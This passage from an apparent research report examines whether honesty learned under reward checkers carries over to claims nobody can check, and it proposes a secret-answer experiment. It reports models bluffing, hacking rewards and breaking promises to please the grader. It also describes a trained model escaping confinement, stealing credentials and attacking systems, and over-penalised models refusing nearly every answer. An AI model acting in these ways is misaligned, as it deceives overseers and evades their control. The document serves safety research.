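| Proofs three levels deep | 0.92 | Lottery | 0–0.2% (3 runs) |

Below the threshold, bluffs crowd out honest attempts, but under a checker the remaining attempts also improve. The race in the title is between these two effects. In the four runs in the first row, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b from 0.95 to about 1.07 before the honest attempts had disappeared. There was no such increase in the lottery runs.

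The bluffing models still distinguished internally between puzzles that had a derivation and puzzles that didn't. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training and not updated afterwards, ranked a pair with one puzzle of each kind correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time. But at its original cutoff, it labelled 55 to 98 percent of the puzzles without a derivation as having one, as the models themselves now did. Training had therefore changed the models' internal activity as well as the wording of their answers.

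### Paying too much for honesty

On code, raising r too far made the models call many correct programs buggy. Each update towards "buggy" on a buggy program also makes the model more likely to call correct programs buggy, and above a certain value of pr/b this effect outweighs the updates on the correct programs themselves. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen above about 2.2. When pr/b was 2, the two code models called 79 and 78 percent of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. When it was 3, they found 93 and 87 percent of the bugs but called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct.

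For honesty on code to rise from the first step, pr/b has to be above about 2.1, which is just below the ceiling. With p at 0.7, r would have to lie between 3.0 and 3.1. A ratio between 1 and 2.1 can also produce an honest model, but the model bluffs more at first. At 1.25, both models' honesty on code fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped.

The proposed remedy is to start training at a high reward ratio and lower it later. The early phase raises the success rate and stabilizes the other verdicts, so the model can then train at a ratio that would have made training fail at the start. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded the model only for verified answers, then switched to the rewards in the third row of the table. Three runs ended 78 to 82 percent honest, compared with 20 to 47 percent without the first phase.

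All three runs started from the same generously trained model, and the researchers tried the schedule only on logic puzzles, where they saw little sign of the ceiling. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result comes from one run. The exact ceiling probably won't carry over to other settings, but the comparison of pr with b is simple enough that it probably will.

### If the certificate is a citation

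None of these experiments involved citations, so this example is an analogy. A claim that an idea is new resembles the verdict "correct", because one earlier paper can refute it but no search can prove it. Suppose an assistant has to say whether an idea is new. It earns a reward of b for answering "new", without a check, and r for answering "not new" if it cites an earlier paper and a judge agrees that the paper contains the idea. If the assistant can find such a paper for 70 percent of old ideas, calling old ideas new earns more on average unless r is at least 1.43 times b. If some ideas really are new, r would have to be even higher at the start. If r were too high, the assistant would begin to call new ideas old and cite loosely related papers.

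The analogy is weakest at the checker, because a computer that runs a program on a given input almost never gets the result wrong, while citation judges often err. If the assistant finds the right paper half the time, and the judge wrongly accepts a fifth of its other citations, then p, the share of citations the judge accepts, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Training can raise p by improving the searches or by finding more papers that fool the judge, and either way it could come to favor verdicts that look honest.

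Existing rewards may already fall below the threshold. Shao and colleagues trained their open assistant with a formula that gives a sentence needing no citation as many points as a perfectly cited one, so r/b equals 1 and pr/b falls below 1 as soon as any citation fails. Their separate reward for content creates an opposing incentive, which may be why no collapse occurred.

An assistant can also decline to make the claim. In the maths condition, the safe answer was "I don't know" and wrong answers lost points, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If the penalty is above about 2.3 points, a model that is right 70 percent of the time scores better by saying "I don't know" than by answering. Two runs with a penalty of roughly nine points ended with the model claiming ignorance on nearly every problem. A harsh enough penalty for failed citations could likewise lead an assistant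 to report that it found nothing.

### Weak teachers and easy questions

Earlier experiments tested a different kind of carry-over, from supervision that is poor or limited to easy cases. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. They scored the result by how much of the gap between the two it closed:

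performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 80 percent when trained on correct labels and 75 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered three quarters of the gap (15 of 20 points). The strong models generally did better than their weak teachers, though by much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

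These results favour the hopeful view that oversight carries over to claims nobody can check, since the strong models mostly didn't copy their teachers' mistakes. But a small model's mistakes are fairly haphazard, while a citation judge errs in regular ways that are easier to learn, such as accepting vague wording. The hard questions were also the same kind of task as the easy ones, whereas judging novelty is a different task from citing accurately.

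A later result shows how agents can game such a score. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written summary, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the performance gap on an alignment problem, far more than human researchers did, but also found ways to hack the reward. The summary doesn't give enough detail to show how much of the 97 percent would remain without the hacks.

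### Rewards for open-ended answers

Developers can extend training beyond questions with one right answer by writing a rubric, a list of what a good response should do. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one of their examples, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease cannot find a trial that the assistant mentioned earlier. The rubric rewards the model for plainly retracting the claim and for not inventing another reference.

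They replaced 5 percent of a standard training mixture with such conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of compute. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety and similar matters, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

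This is the best evidence here that honesty can carry over from one area to another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They got the same pattern on GPT-OSS-20B and much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their data were not good enough to improve newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

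The result still doesn't cover claims that nobody can check, because all 53 evaluations have a grader. A model that had learned to predict what graders reward, including honesty, could improve on all of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment evaluations correlated only weakly across OpenAI's models, at 0.107 on average. Good behaviour on one measure is therefore a poor guide to behaviour on another chosen at random, although their trait score correlated at 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy.

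### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two rules by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals, with a different set for each copy. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The second described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. After training on the first set, a model should keep the promise more often if it follows its developers and break it more often if it follows the grader.

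They tried this on two checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents as after it had seen those in the first column. Its behaviour changed mainly when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. It then kept the promise 91 percent of the time, so an overseer who saw only that behaviour would have called the model honest.

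The researchers found a similar trend on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while its preferences among the other parties changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

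The honesty test compares only two checkpoints, and invented documents can differ in unintended ways. The method did, however, identify whom test models were following when they had been trained to please a known party. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji did not find the effect when trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. That was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on verifiable rewards ends up following its grader.

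*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training should favour working out what the grader wants, even if this habit starts out rare, because it helps in every training environment, while a trick that works in one is useless in the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait spread, and such measurements could help to test that argument. If the argument is right, adding citation checks to an already varied mixture could strengthen the habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that such motivations are far from certain to arise, especially if developers take steps to let well-behaved models score equally well.

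*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) shows how differently a model can behave with and without a clear grader. The researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its confinement, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found the problem very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests.

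That is mildly encouraging for uncheckable claims, since the model seemed to behave well when nobody was scoring it. But those evaluations looked for sabotage and similar misconduct, and a model can avoid both while still overstating how thorough its search was. Good behaviour in one setting has also failed to carry over to another before. In an earlier Anthropic study, a model that had learned to cheat appeared aligned in chat after safety training but remained misaligned when programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

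### An experiment with secret answers

All these studies stop short of the case that matters for research assistants. A direct test would train an assistant on citation checks, then measure its honesty about claims that the overseer cannot check but whose answers the experimenter secretly holds. The assistant has to be able to find out the truth, because otherwise a false claim might show only ignorance. Returning to the invented review of nurse phone calls, the experimenter could use claims like these:

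| Claim in the report | What the assistant can see | What the checker can see | Where the secret answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We pooled all the trials in the library" | Seven trials | Five of the seven | The full library |
| "We planned one analysis, and it found an effect" | All 20 analyses that it ran | The report | The log of its actions |
| "The calls work by improving medication use" | Simulated patients on whom it can run trials | The cited articles | The program that generated the patients |

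The table omits claims about importance because they have no known answer that the experimenter could hide. Each kind of claim should be true in half of the cases. Otherwise, a model that always reported an incomplete search would look perfectly honest, just as a model that labeled every program buggy would find every bug. The experimenter should also count the claims in each report, since leaving out risky ones would raise the share that are true.

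Four versions of the same assistant would then go through training. The first gets a reward for the content of its reports and nothing for citations. The second also gets a reward for citations that pass a support check. In the third, a lottery pays for citations at the rate at which the starting model's would have passed, which shows whether any change comes from the checking or just from citing more. The fourth gets the content reward plus a reward for honesty on a separate set of secret-answer claims, and so shows how honest the assistant could become. By analogy with the performance gap,

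carry-over = (honesty with citation checks − honesty with neither) / (honesty with secret answers − honesty with neither)

If the three versions in this formula were honest about 66, 60 and 80 percent of the secret-answer claims, the carry-over would be (66 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 30 percent.

A positive figure would not by itself show which rule the model had learned. To find out, the experimenter could use the method of Højmark and colleagues and fine-tune some copies of the model on documents saying that auditors later check unsourced claims, and other copies on documents saying that nobody ever does. The results would differ depending on which rule the model had learned.

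| Rule the assistant learned | Citations | Secret-answer claims | Effect of believing that auditors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | Better | More honest | Small |
| Say what the checker accepts | Better | No better, or worse | Large |
| Cite accurately, otherwise carry on | Better | Unchanged | Same as before training |

Variation between training runs is a bigger difficulty than the number of claims. The experimenter needs about 350 independent claims per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in honesty from 60 to 70 percent, but training runs vary much more than that calculation allows for. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's comparisons, two runs with identical settings looked alike for 30 steps, and then one recovered and the other did not. Each version would therefore need several runs, which makes small open models the practical place to start, even though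 they may be less able to work out what their grader rewards.

A second round could use a checker with a known flaw, such as rejecting every citation to a conference abstract because its database contains none. Suppose the two trials that found no effect exist only as abstracts. When nobody is checking, a truthful assistant would still include them and report an average reduction of about 16 percent. An assistant that had learned what the checker accepts would leave them out and report 22 percent, even though it cited every trial it pooled correctly.
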